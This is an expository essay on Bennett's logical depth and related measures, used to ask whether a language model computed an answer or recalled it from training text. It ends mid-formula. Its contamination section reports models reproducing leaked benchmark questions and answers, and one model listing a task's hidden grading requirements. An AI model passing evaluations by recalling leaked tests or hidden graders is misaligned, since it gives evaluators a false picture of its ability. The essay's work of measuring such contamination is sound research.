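# Logical depth as a test of whether a language model computed its output or retrieved it

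## Programs, descriptions and memorised text

Logical depth measures how much computation it takes to produce a string of symbols from a nearly shortest description of it. The physicist Charles Bennett devised the measure, and in *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) he linked it to the evidence within organised objects of a long causal history. The idea applies naturally to language models, which are AI systems that learn to generate text from very large collections of it. A model that gives a correct proof, a long calculation or a fluent page may have worked it out or reproduced it from its training text, and the output can look the same either way.

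In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of these problems already had published solutions. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Erdős Problem 397 was a question from China's 2012 selection test for its Mathematical Olympiad team. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, describes a larger screening in which researchers ran an AI system on 700 Erdős problems labelled open. They counted 13 as addressed. Five of the solutions appeared to be new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature.

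An earlier solution to a problem does not show how the model reached its own, because the model may never have seen it, or may have seen it and still solved the problem afresh. A failed search for an earlier solution is also inconclusive. For Erdős Problem 728, a forum participant with a strong record of finding earlier solutions searched and found none, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can rule one out. In August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, each with a certificate in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Such a certificate establishes that the proof is correct, but not how much of it the model assembled from stored pieces.

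People who evaluate models care about this because a score earned by recall does not predict performance on new problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and many benchmarks are on the public web, where much training text comes from. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models (models before any tuning for conversation) on 20 benchmarks, in which each model could keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with further test questions in order, with their correct answers, though none of them were in its input. Its average score was 85.17, the highest of the four. When every leaked question was marked wrong, its average fell to 68.55, the lowest. The second average may be too low, because a model that has seen a question may also be able to solve it.

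Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which holds 5,000 competition problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers, scores fell to practically zero, the same level as models that had never seen the test. The largest model had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the models had hardly any mathematical ability apart from recall. The experiment therefore isolates recall, but it does not show that a large model trained on the same leaked questions could answer only by recall.

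### Strings and their shortest programs

Defining "already stored" precisely requires a measure of how much description a text needs. The theory works with bit strings, which are finite sequences of 0s and 1s. Any text becomes a bit string when a computer saves it to a file. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, including programs that simulate other computers. For a fixed universal machine, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print x and halt. The programs are self-delimiting, which means the machine can tell from the program itself where it ends.

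*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) uses the first ten billion decimal digits of π as an example. The digits 0 to 9 appear about equally often, so a code based on their frequencies needs about 3.3 bits per digit, or about 33 billion bits in total. A program that sums the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) takes only a few lines, so K is tiny. But K ignores running time, and this series converges so slowly that each further digit takes roughly ten times as many terms as the one before, so no physical computer would ever finish. Logical depth takes running time into account.

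Switching from one universal machine to another changes the complexity of a string x by at most a constant that does not depend on x. If U and V are universal machines, some program of fixed length b makes U simulate V. Running that program followed by V's shortest program for x makes U print x, so the complexity of x on U is at most its complexity on V plus b. The same argument with U and V swapped gives a bound in the other direction. For long strings, the difference is usually negligible.

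The constant can be large, though. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, answered a sceptic who asked whether the complexity of Feigenbaum's constants, two numbers from chaos theory, fell when mathematicians learned how to compute them. It did not, because K depends on which programs exist, not on which ones anybody has found. A reader, Daniel Franke, then pointed out that adding a command to the programming language Lisp that prints these constants would shrink the shortest program to that one command. His point is fair, and it applies strongly to a language model, which amounts to a programming language with an enormous built-in library.

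The conditional complexity K(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y as input. A program can ignore y, so the extra input never raises the complexity by more than a constant, but it can lower it greatly. Suppose y is a library of 2^40 characters (about a trillion) that contains x. A program for x then needs about 40 bits for the position where x starts, a few more for its length, and a short instruction to copy it. This is true even if x is a proof that took a century to find.

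The print program, at the opposite extreme, contains x verbatim and writes it out. It runs fast and is about as long as x, so K(x) is at most the length of x plus a small overhead. A string is incompressible if no program that outputs it is significantly shorter than its print program.

Counting shows that most strings are incompressible. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1 programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of n bits have a program that saves more than 10 bits. Self-delimiting programs are scarcer than arbitrary bit strings, so the fraction is also below 1 in 1,000 for a saving of exactly 10 bits. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) gives the general result that at least a fraction 1 − 2^(−c) of the strings of length n have complexity n − c or more. Coin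 tosses will almost never produce a string with a description 100 bits shorter than itself, so chance is a very poor explanation of a string that has one.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a sampling procedure picks one. The new token is added to the sequence, and the process repeats until the procedure picks a special end token.

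A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. They hold everything the model retains from training. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. The weights cannot hold all of that text word for word, because it is over 200 times their size. They can hold some passages, many facts, and procedures that apply to inputs that were not in the training text.

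A forward pass runs the input through the model's layers in order and produces one token. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that each position reads only from the layer below during a pass, so information moves at most L steps in a model of L layers. The computation per pass grows a little with the length of the input but doesn't depend on which tokens the input contains, so producing the word "the" takes about as much computation as producing the last digit of a long product.

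A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and then reads back as input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls models that work this way "reasoning systems". *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a person in a room with a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can read the board and add one word in each interval. The person keeps only what is on the board, and a language model likewise carries results from one pass to the next only through its tokens. (Implementations do keep some internal values to save time, but the model could recompute all of these from the tokens.) A chain of T tokens thus gives the model T passes in sequence. But a chain is not necessarily fresh work, because training text is full of worked solutions and a model can recite one of them line by line.

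### From probabilities to a code length

The probabilities that a model assigns to tokens turn directly into a description length. If a text consists of n tokens and the model gave them probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each one in light of the tokens before it, then the code length of the text is

−log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ bits.

A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten.

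The method behind the formula is arithmetic coding. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into segments, one for each possible first token, with lengths equal to their probabilities. It then takes the segment for the text's first token, divides it in proportion to the probabilities for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. The length of the last segment equals the probability of the whole text. A binary fraction with enough digits to specify a point inside this segment identifies the text, and anyone who has the model can repeat the divisions to recover it. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) shows that the shortest such fraction is less than 2 bits longer than the code length, provided the sum includes the end token.

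The conditional complexity K(text given weights and prompt) is at most the code length plus a constant for the decoding program. This bound depends on the weights being given. Hu states the general inequality, which adds the length of a description of the model when the model is not given. For the 32-gigabyte example, writing out the weights in full adds about 256 billion bits, which makes the bound useless for a single page.

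If a model assigns probability 0.99 to every token of a 100-token passage, the code length is about 1.5 bits. At probability 1/16 per token, it would be 400 bits. Neither code length shows whether the model had stored the passage. The bound holds in only one direction, so a large code length doesn't rule out a short program. A model that cannot compute π needs 3.3 bits for each digit, though a short program generates the digits. A small code length may mean that the passage is stored, that it follows from a rule the model has learned, or that the prompt revealed it. According to Pass, a single token in the prompt can cut the code length of a long output by hundreds of bits, much as a short key decrypts a long message.

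Once a model has written a chain of thought, encoding the final answer may take almost no further bits, because the chain already contains it. The probability of the answer given the prompt alone is an average over all the chains the model might have written, so summing the token log-probabilities along one chain does not give it.

### Copied text, recalled answers and learned methods

Memorised text is training text that a model can reproduce because its weights store it. Morris and colleagues point out that a suitable prompt can make a language model print almost any string, so producing a text does not prove that the model memorised it. Tests for memorisation differ in how they deal with this. Before any test, one has to separate three things that people loosely call retrieval.

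Verbatim copying is the plainest sign of memorisation. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) splits a training passage in two, gives the model the opening and checks whether it continues with the exact remainder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, while writing out programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, reproduced the original's misspelling "examble", which it would not have derived by reasoning about the problem.

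A recalled answer puts stored content into new wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues test for what they call factual memorisation by asking questions about facts that the model has met only inside documents. A proof of Problem 397 could well be a recalled answer, with its idea from 2012 and its wording from 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a case in which a music task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but gave no vocal ranges. Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four ranges that a hidden test checks when it was asked to list its instructions. Any harmony textbook gives vocal ranges, so this case alone proves little. The rate across tasks is better evidence. Under the same probe, an automatic judge flagged hidden requirements on 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and 6 of 66 for the earlier Kimi-K3.

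A model that has learned a method stores a procedure in its weights and applies it to each case. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text containing the problem 2^100 and its answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that later prints this number may have memorised the digits, or it may have learned to multiply. To find out which, one can ask the model for a power that is not in the training text.

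In practice, the boundary between a recalled answer and a learned method is blurred. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and one that has seen 10,000. The first may need real multi-step reasoning to solve the next such problem, while the second may only need to complete a very familiar pattern.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied this grey area in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, for items that pose a benchmark problem in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. They then trained the model further on copies or reworded versions of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles.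 Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. It did not change on a related set of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on them before the extra training. Still, the model seems to have learned something broader than a list of answers and much narrower than skill at reasoning, whereas the tiny models of Schaeffer and colleagues, which failed as soon as a number changed, had learned only the list.

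Code length does not distinguish these cases. A copied passage and a correctly computed product can both take only a bit or two to encode with the model, while a recalled fact in fresh wording may take hundreds of bits, nearly all of them for the phrasing. The copied passage and the product differ in how much work the model does between prompt and answer, which code length does not measure.

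## Bennett's definition of logical depth

Bennett wanted to measure the work behind an object from the object alone, and he had living things and their by-products in mind as much as strings. *Complexity in the Universe* gives the example of a beer-can pull-tab lying on the ground, which is trivial and worthless but hardly conceivable except as the product of a long biological and cultural evolution. Shattered glass needs no such history, because one hammer blow explains why its fragments fit together in intricate detail. Age alone does not make an object deep either. Old rock contains isotope ratios that record the time since it solidified, but its long history was uneventful enough for a computer to simulate quickly.

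*Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) traces the first appearance of logical depth in print to a 1977 paper by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who quoted Bennett's description of a deep structure as "superficially random but subtly redundant". Bennett published the full theory in 1988, in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity*.

Bennett treats each program that prints a string x as a hypothesis about where x came from, and the program's run as the corresponding history. A universal machine can carry out any formal deduction and, presumably, simulate any physical process, so the programs for x cover all the possible explanations. Occam's razor favours the shortest program. A longer one contains bits that a better explanation would have derived, which Bennett calls ad hoc assumptions. If the shortest program is the most plausible explanation, its running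 time is the number of steps in the most plausible history.

### From the shortest program to a stable definition

Bennett's first attempt defined depth as the running time of the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program for x has 9,999 bits and runs for a trillion steps, while the print program has 10,000 bits and finishes in 20,000 steps. The definition makes x a trillion steps deep because of a one-bit difference in program length, which is as much evidence as one coin toss provides. If one bit of x changes, the print program may become the shortest, and the depth then drops to 20,000 steps. Switching to another universal machine can have the same effect, because it changes program lengths by a few bits.

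A second definition allows some slack by taking the fastest program among those at most s bits longer than the shortest. In the example, one bit of slack admits the print program, so x is correctly classed as shallow. This definition is much more robust, but it depends on one program at a time, so it can miss a fast explanation spread over many programs. Suppose a randomised search finds x quickly using 500 coin tosses, whatever their outcome. The search corresponds to 2^500 different programs, one for each sequence of tosses, and each is about 500 bits longer than it would be without the tosses. If no other program is both fast and short, a definition with 300 bits of slack counts x as deep, although the randomised search produces it quickly. Bennett thought it possible, though unproven, that some strings have a high probability of being produced quickly even though no single program for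 them is both short and fast.

The definition he settled on looks at whether the program itself is compressible:

**A string x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits.**

A program p is compressible by s bits if K(p) is at most the length of p minus s. A footnote in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) explains that the second attempt compared the length of p with K(x), while the final definition compares it with K(p). A program that is nearly as short as possible for x counts as plausible under both, since any much shorter description of the program would also be a shorter description of x. The programs with 500 coin tosses count only under the final definition, because they are long but nearly all incompressible, as coin tosses are. Under that definition, x is therefore shallow. The survey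 *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) notes that the intuition has changed, and that a string is now deep if all the programs that produce it in reasonable time are compressible.

"The logical depth of x at significance s" is often a more convenient term. It means the shortest running time among the programs for x that can be compressed by no more than s bits. The two formulations differ by at most one bit of significance.

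The number d measures work, and s measures how strong the evidence for that work is. If x is d-deep with s bits of significance, then anyone who maintains that x arose in fewer than d steps must accept s bits of coincidence. The two numbers are like effect size and statistical significance in an experiment, where a large effect may rest on weak evidence and a tiny one on overwhelming evidence. Raising s allows more programs to qualify as plausible, so the depth falls or stays the same, and one extra bit can sometimes reduce it greatly. Bennett considers it an advantage that the definition keeps d and s separate, because any single score would need an arbitrary exchange rate between them. As he puts it in *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself*, even a microscopic fossil can validate an evolutionary process of any length.

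### The probability version

Bennett also defined depth without mentioning compressibility. Suppose that a universal machine takes its program from a series of fair coin tosses. The chance that it reads one particular program p is 2^(−length of p). The algorithmic probability P(x) is the total chance that the machine prints x and halts:

P(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print x.

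Short programs dominate this sum, and −log₂ P(x) equals K(x) up to a constant, a result of the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Now let P_t(x) be the part of the sum that comes from programs that halt within t steps. The string x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b).

In other words, of all the random computations that end in x, fewer than one in 2^b finish within t steps. Bennett treats this as a statistical test of the null hypothesis that x came from a process of at most t steps. One can reject that hypothesis at the 2^(−b) level, as less likely than b coin tosses all landing tails. When b is 20, the level is less than one in a million. Bennett concedes that the confidence parameter "may seem a nuisance", but it is needed because any string has many possible origins, and the string alone never makes one of them certain.

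*On the rate of decrease in logical depth* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2017) gives a short two-part proof that the two versions nearly coincide.

Suppose first that every program that prints x within d steps is compressible by at least c bits. We can replace each of these programs with its shortest description and a fixed instruction to decode the description and run the result. Each replacement is at least c bits shorter than the original, apart from the constant length of the instruction, so the replacements' total probability is at least 2^(c − constant) times that of the originals. Their total probability also cannot exceed P(x), because they all print x. Hence P_d(x)/P(x) is at most 2^(−c + constant), and a string that is deep by the program version is also deep by the probability version.

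Suppose that the programs that print x within d steps account for less than 2^(−B) of P(x). One can then give each of these programs a codeword B bits shorter than the program itself. This multiplies their share by 2^B, which is possible because the share was less than 2^(−B). Decoding such a codeword requires B, which takes K(B) bits to describe. So every fast program can be compressed by at least B − K(B) bits, minus a constant. K(B) grows only about as fast as the logarithm of B, so the correction is small when B is in the hundreds or thousands. Antunes and colleagues add that the complexity of the time limit d can replace K(B) if that is smaller, as it will be when d is a round number such as 2^1000.

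The probability version can be used to define a string that is certainly deep. Bennett takes the first string of N bits, in alphabetical order, whose probability of arising within 2^N steps is less than 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist because the probabilities of all strings add up to less than 1, so at most 2^(N/2) of the 2^N strings can have a probability of 2^(−N/2) or more. This description is also a program for the string. It needs about log₂ N bits to specify N and a constant number c for the instructions, so P(x) is at least about 2^(−log₂ N − c). The string is therefore 2^N-deep with about N/2 − log₂ N − c bits of confidence. For N = 10,000, that is nearly 5,000 bits, if c is small. Nobody could run the program, because its running time is doubly exponential in N. The construction proves that deep strings exist but gives little indication of which familiar strings are deep.

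### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let x be a string of 10,000 bits with three known programs:

- a program of 200 bits that runs for a billion steps,
- a program of 700 bits that runs for a million steps,
- a print program of 10,040 bits that runs for 20,000 steps.

All three lengths include overhead, meaning the instructions and whatever the machine needs to tell where the program ends, so the print program is longer than x.

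These figures alone do not determine the depth of x, because x has infinitely many other programs, so the example needs three assumptions. The first is that no program for x is shorter than 200 bits, so K(x) = 200. The second is that the two faster programs contain only information that the 200-bit program generates. This is automatically true of the print program, which can be produced by running the 200-bit program and putting a print instruction in front of its output. It has to be assumed for the 700-bit program. Its extra 500 bits might be intermediate results that the slow program computes, in which case a 200-bit description reproduces them. If they were random instead, the 700-bit program would be incompressible and x would be only a million steps deep. The third assumption is that every program that finishes in under a billion steps is compressible by at least 500 bits, every program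 that finishes in under a million is compressible by at least 9,840, and no program finishes in under 20,000.

Ignoring small constants, the 200-bit program cannot be compressed, the 700-bit program can be compressed by 500 bits, and the print program can be compressed by 10,040 − 200 = 9,840 bits.

| Bits of significance required | Depth of x in steps | Fastest program that still counts as plausible |
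|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | 1,000,000,000 | the 200-bit program |
| 501 to 9,840 | 1,000,000 | the 700-bit program |
| more than 9,840 | 20,000 | the print program |

So the evidence that x took at least a million steps is far stronger than the evidence that it took at least a billion. But 500 bits of evidence, which corresponds to 500 tails in a row, is already enough for any practical question.

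The probability version gives the same result. The slow program contributes 2^(−200) to P(x), the 700-bit program 2^(−700), and the print program 2^(−10,040). With a time limit of at least a million steps but less than a billion, P_t(x)/P(x) is about 2^(−700)/2^(−200) = 2^(−500). With a limit below a million, it is about 2^(−9,840).

After a talk by Bennett, a questioner named Miller asked how long a message has to be for the definition to work. Bennett answered that it must be longer than the programs that let one simple universal machine simulate another, which are typically a few thousand bits. On a real machine, constants of that size would be much larger than a 200-bit program, so the arithmetic above would not hold.

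Running times also depend on the machine more than program lengths do. Bennett gives the example of a machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. A computation that takes a million steps on the faster machine would take about a trillion on the slower one. Depth can therefore distinguish a short computation from an enormously longer one, but the exact number of steps means little.

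### The slow growth law

Bennett's slow growth law guarantees that a short, fast procedure cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, as we would expect of a measure of accumulated work. Suppose a short, fixed procedure turns x into y in t steps. If y is (d + t)-deep with s bits of significance, then x was already d-deep with s − c bits, where c covers the length of the procedure and some fixed overhead.

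To see why, suppose a program p prints x in fewer than d steps. Putting the procedure in front of p gives a combined program that runs p and then converts the result into y. It finishes in fewer than d + t steps, ignoring the time taken to pass the result along (a full proof allows for a polynomial slowdown here). Since y is deep, the combined program is compressible by at least s bits. Removing the procedure recovers p, so p must be compressible by at least s − c bits. This holds for every program that prints x in fewer than d steps, so x is deep by definition.

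A long procedure counts as part of the starting string. Otherwise one could put a deep string inside the procedure and output it almost immediately.

Random processes need a weaker law, because coin tosses could produce a deep string by luck. Suppose the procedure computes y from x and a sequence r of coin tosses. Suppose also that x is shallow, with a fast program p that is compressible by fewer than s bits. The procedure, p and r together form a fast program for y. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−k), r cannot be compressed by more than k bits, even given the shortest description of p. Then the combined program is compressible by fewer than s + k bits, plus a constant, so y is shallow at that level. The chance of gaining k bits of significance is therefore at most about 2^(−k), which is less than one in a million for 20 bits.

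Bennett's biological example is a flask of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics permits the nutrient to turn into a bacterial culture. Under the slow growth law, however, this is overwhelmingly improbable in a short time without a seed bacterium, though depth can grow over geological time.

For infinite sequences, the law has a stricter form. In *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, Bienvenu and Porter (2024) call a sequence strongly deep if, under every computable time limit, the shortest programs that produce its initial segments are longer than the shortest programs with no time limit, by a margin that grows without bound as the segments get longer. If a procedure with a computable limit on its running time turns one sequence into a strongly deep one, the original was strongly deep too. They also prove that an algorithm with an endless supply of coin tosses has probability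 zero of producing a strongly deep sequence, however long it runs.

### Copies, padding and noise

The slow growth law implies that copying hardly changes depth. One short program turns x into two copies of x, and another recovers x by deleting one of them. Both programs are fast, so neither string can be much deeper than the other. A copy of a deep text is as deep as the original, whatever made the copy. Bennett compares this to adding a bacterium to the flask, where the first bacterium adds a great deal of complexity and its many descendants add little more.

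Padding with zeros works the same way, apart from the few bits needed to specify the number of zeros. If the padding is random, stripping it off recovers x, so the padded string is at least about as deep as x. By the law for random processes, it is very unlikely to be much deeper. But writing out copies or padding takes time, so a very long addition raises the running time by at least its own length.

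Noise weakens the evidence that a string took a lot of computation to produce, but leaves the estimated amount of computation largely unchanged. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 bits in the worked example flip at random. Listing which ones takes about 800 bits, so the slow program grows from 200 bits to about 1,000 and the million-step program from 700 to about 1,500. The print program stays at 10,040 bits because the damaged string is as long as the original. If no shorter or faster program exists, the damaged string is still a billion steps deep with 500 bits of significance. Its significance at a depth of a million steps falls from 9,840 bits to about 9,040.

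Heavy noise destroys the evidence. If each bit flips with probability one half, the result is a string of coin tosses, and no program explains it better than the print program. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* describes a similar loss of depth in a simple simulated system that starts from an orderly state. The system's depth grows at first along with its history, but after an extremely long run the state is shallow again because too little evidence of that history survives.

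### Relative depth and ambitious strings

After Bennett's talk, a questioner named Albrecht described an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H", a case much like the Lisp command for Feigenbaum's constants. Bennett replied that there is no problem if the operating system counts as part of the program. If it counts as part of the computer, the computer is no longer simple, and complexities measured on it can differ from the usual ones by up to the amount of information in the genome.

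Relative depth makes explicit what information a program is given. A string y is d-deep relative to x, with s bits of significance, if every program that computes y from x in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits given x. Any string is shallow relative to itself, or to a library that contains it, because a tiny program can copy it.

Relative to information that helps with only part of the computation, x has an intermediate depth. In the worked example, suppose the faster program's 500 extra bits are a table of intermediate results that contains no information about the other 200 bits. Relative to this table, x is only a million steps deep, because a 200-bit program can now compute it in that time.

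Two shallow strings can be deep relative to each other. Let x be a deep string, r a string of coin tosses of the same length, and z the string made by flipping each bit of r wherever x has a 1. Taken alone, z is as random as r, and both are almost certainly shallow. But comparing them bit by bit quickly recovers x, so computing z from r takes as much work as computing x, and the pair is deep. This is consistent with the slow growth law because z was made using x, which was already deep.

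Bennett calls a string ambitious if a universal machine given it as input runs for a long time and then halts. The 200-bit program in the worked example is ambitious because it runs for a billion steps, but it is shallow as a string. It is incompressible, so a print program that writes out its 200 bits is a plausible and fast explanation of it. An ambitious string determines a long computation, but only the output contains evidence that anybody has carried out that computation.

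## Where compressibility and depth come apart

An ephemeris is a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of, say, a century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner a long calculation. *Algorithmic statistics* quotes this example from Bennett's 1988 paper, which attributes the value of such a message to its "buried redundancy", the parts that the receiver could have worked out, but only with considerable effort.

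An ordinary compressor such as gzip finds only simple redundancy, which it removes by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones and giving frequent symbols shorter codes. Kolmogorov complexity accounts for all redundancy, including the kind gzip misses, and logical depth measures how long that redundancy takes to regenerate. A highly compressible string can therefore be shallow, and a string can be deep even if gzip cannot compress it.

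A string of a million zeros has nearly the lowest complexity possible for its length, and a string of a million coin tosses has nearly the highest, but both are shallow. A two-line loop quickly prints the zeros. The tosses have no description much shorter than a program that stores them and prints them, which also runs quickly. A deep string has a description much shorter than itself, but computing the string from any such description takes a long time.

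### The digits of pi

The digits of π look random, but a short program generates them. Bennett used them as an example when he introduced depth informally. In a later talk, he said that the second million digits might be deep, because a small slow program produces them (compute two million digits and discard the first million) and he knew of no small fast one. He added that this was unproven.

That program isn't very slow, though. The Gauss–Legendre method, known since the 1970s, roughly doubles the number of correct digits in every round, so n digits take about log₂ n rounds. Each round consists of a few multiplications, divisions and square roots on n-digit numbers, which take at most about n log n steps each. The total is about n(log n)² steps. Two million digits take 21 rounds and a few hundred steps per digit, which a laptop completes in seconds. The series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …) is slow,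 but that doesn't make the digits deep, because one fast and nearly incompressible program is enough to make a string shallow.

The digits of π are mildly deep at best. A program that just prints n stored digits takes about n steps, so π is deeper than a string of random digits by a factor of at most (log n)². Running times on different reasonable machines differ by more than this, and the factor could be smaller still, because there may be a faster short program that no one has discovered.

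A compressor does no better on these digits than on random ones. It can shrink a file that stores each digit as an 8-bit character to an average of 3.4 bits per digit, because the best code for ten equally common symbols gives six of them 3 bits and four of them 4 bits.

### Pseudorandom strings

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the generator in JAX, a library for numerical computing. This generator uses the seed as a key to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.

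Suppose a generator turns a seed of 256 coin tosses into a million bits. The complexity of the output is at most about 256 bits, plus the bits needed to write down the generator's program and the number one million. A compressor still can't shorten the output, because if it could, it would be a fast way to distinguish the output from coin tosses.

The million-bit output is shallow even though it compresses to a few hundred bits, because the generator and its seed together form a short, fast and nearly incompressible program for it. Recovering the seed from the output is the hard computation. Trying all 2^256 seeds would eventually find the right one, and if the generator is good, nobody knows a much faster method. Bennett calls a string cryptic if every nearly shortest program for it is deep relative to the string itself.

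Finzi and colleagues observed this asymmetry in a trained language model. They used Rule 30, an elementary cellular automaton that researchers believe is hard to run backwards. It updates every cell in a row of 0s and 1s at the same time, using a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. The team applied Rule 30 four times to random rows of 32 cells, hid the first h cells of the starting row, and trained the model to predict the result from the rest. The model's average code length fell towards h bits, the least possible when h random cells are unknown. The computation required to approach this limit grew exponentially with h, which is consistent with trying all 2^h possibilities for the hidden cells and discarding those that conflict with the output so far.

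Pseudorandom output can be deep in special cases. According to Bennett, if strong generators exist, a computer with little memory can produce strings whose depth is exponential in the size of that memory. This might happen if a generator repeatedly updates an N-bit state that starts as all zeros, no shortcut skips the updates, and we keep only what it prints after an enormous number of them. A fast program could produce the same output by storing the late state. But a short description generates that state, so the program is compressible by about N bits, which makes it an implausible explanation of the output if N is large. If the generator started from coin tosses instead, the late state would typically be as random as the first, so the program that stores it would be a good explanation and the output would be shallow. JAX's generator has a shortcut in any case, since it can encrypt the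 billionth number without encrypting the earlier ones.

### A provably deep string, and how to hide it

Diagonalisation means constructing an object that differs from everything on a list. Bennett constructs a deep string this way. It is the first n-bit string in alphabetical order whose probability of arising within 2^n steps is below 2^(−n/2), so it differs from every string that fast computations are likely to print.

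A good compressor reduces this string to about half its length by removing the n/2 or more zeros at its start. The string must begin this way because 2^(n/2) strings begin with n/2 zeros and their probabilities add up to less than 1, so at least one of them has a probability below 2^(−n/2). The first string in alphabetical order with a probability that low must therefore be one of them. The compressor cannot shorten the string much further, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a fast program for it. If that program had fewer than n/2 bits, the string would be too probable to meet the definition. The rest of the string looks random to any practical program, even though a description of a few lines determines it.

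If we flip coin tosses wherever a deep string has a 1, the result alone is almost certainly shallow, but the result and the original tosses together are deep, as in the earlier example. With Bennett's string, this pair has a complexity of only about n + log₂ n bits, but a compressor needs about 3n/2 bits because it can save bits only in the half of the positions where the two strings agree.

The table compares the six strings at 100 bits of significance. It assumes that n is in the millions and ignores constants.

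| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Size after ordinary compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| n zeros | about log₂ n bits | about n steps | under 1% of n |
| n coin tosses | about n bits | about n steps | about n bits |
| First n decimal digits of π | about log₂ n bits | at most about n(log n)² steps | about 3.4n bits, as for random digits |
| n pseudorandom bits from a random seed of k bits | at most about k + log₂ n bits | the generator's running time, roughly proportional to n | about n bits |
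| Bennett's diagonal string of n bits | about log₂ n bits | at least 2^n steps | about n/2 bits |
| A deep string of n bits combined with n coin tosses | about n bits | about n steps | about n bits |

Depth can also stay the same when complexity falls sharply. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* describes a hypothetical Earth where pseudorandom choices replace every chance event in its history. Its organisms would have very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program would generate the whole history, but they would be about as deep as real organisms.

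### Omega and the halting list

The halting problem is to determine whether any given program eventually halts, and no program can solve it. Two mathematical objects contain the answers in very different forms.

Chaitin's Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. It equals the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that halt. The first n bits of Ω determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To find out which, one can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one halts. Once the total reaches the number given by those n bits, no program of up to n bits that is still running can halt, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω.

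The halting list has one bit for each program, in order, set to 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. For programs shorter than n bits, the list has 2^n − 1 entries. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues note in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) that the list's complexity is close to n. For n = 30, the list has about a billion bits, but a short program can reconstruct it from 30 bits of Ω.

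The bits of Ω are incompressible up to a constant, so no program that outputs them is much shorter than one that prints them verbatim. Because the print program is fast, the bits are shallow. The halting list is extremely compressible but deep, and as an infinite sequence it is even strongly deep.

Answers also come faster from the list than from Ω. One can look up an entry in the list, but using Ω requires running the parallel search, and no computable function of n bounds how long that takes. Bennett calls an object wise if it is deep and a large, interesting family of other deep objects is shallow relative to it. The halting list is wise, whereas Ω contains the same answers in far more compact form but is too slow to use.

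Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz proved in *Computational Depth and Reducibility* that every weakly useful infinite sequence is strongly deep. A sequence is weakly useful if machines with access to it can compute, within a computable time limit, every member of some non-negligible set of decidable sequences (those that a program can generate). A random sequence such as Ω is never strongly deep, so it cannot be weakly useful, however much information it contains.

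### Computational depth

Logical depth takes a number of bits, the significance, and gives a running time. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006), in *Computational Depth*, reverse this. Their basic measure takes a time limit t and gives a number of bits:

computational depth of x = K^t(x) − K(x),

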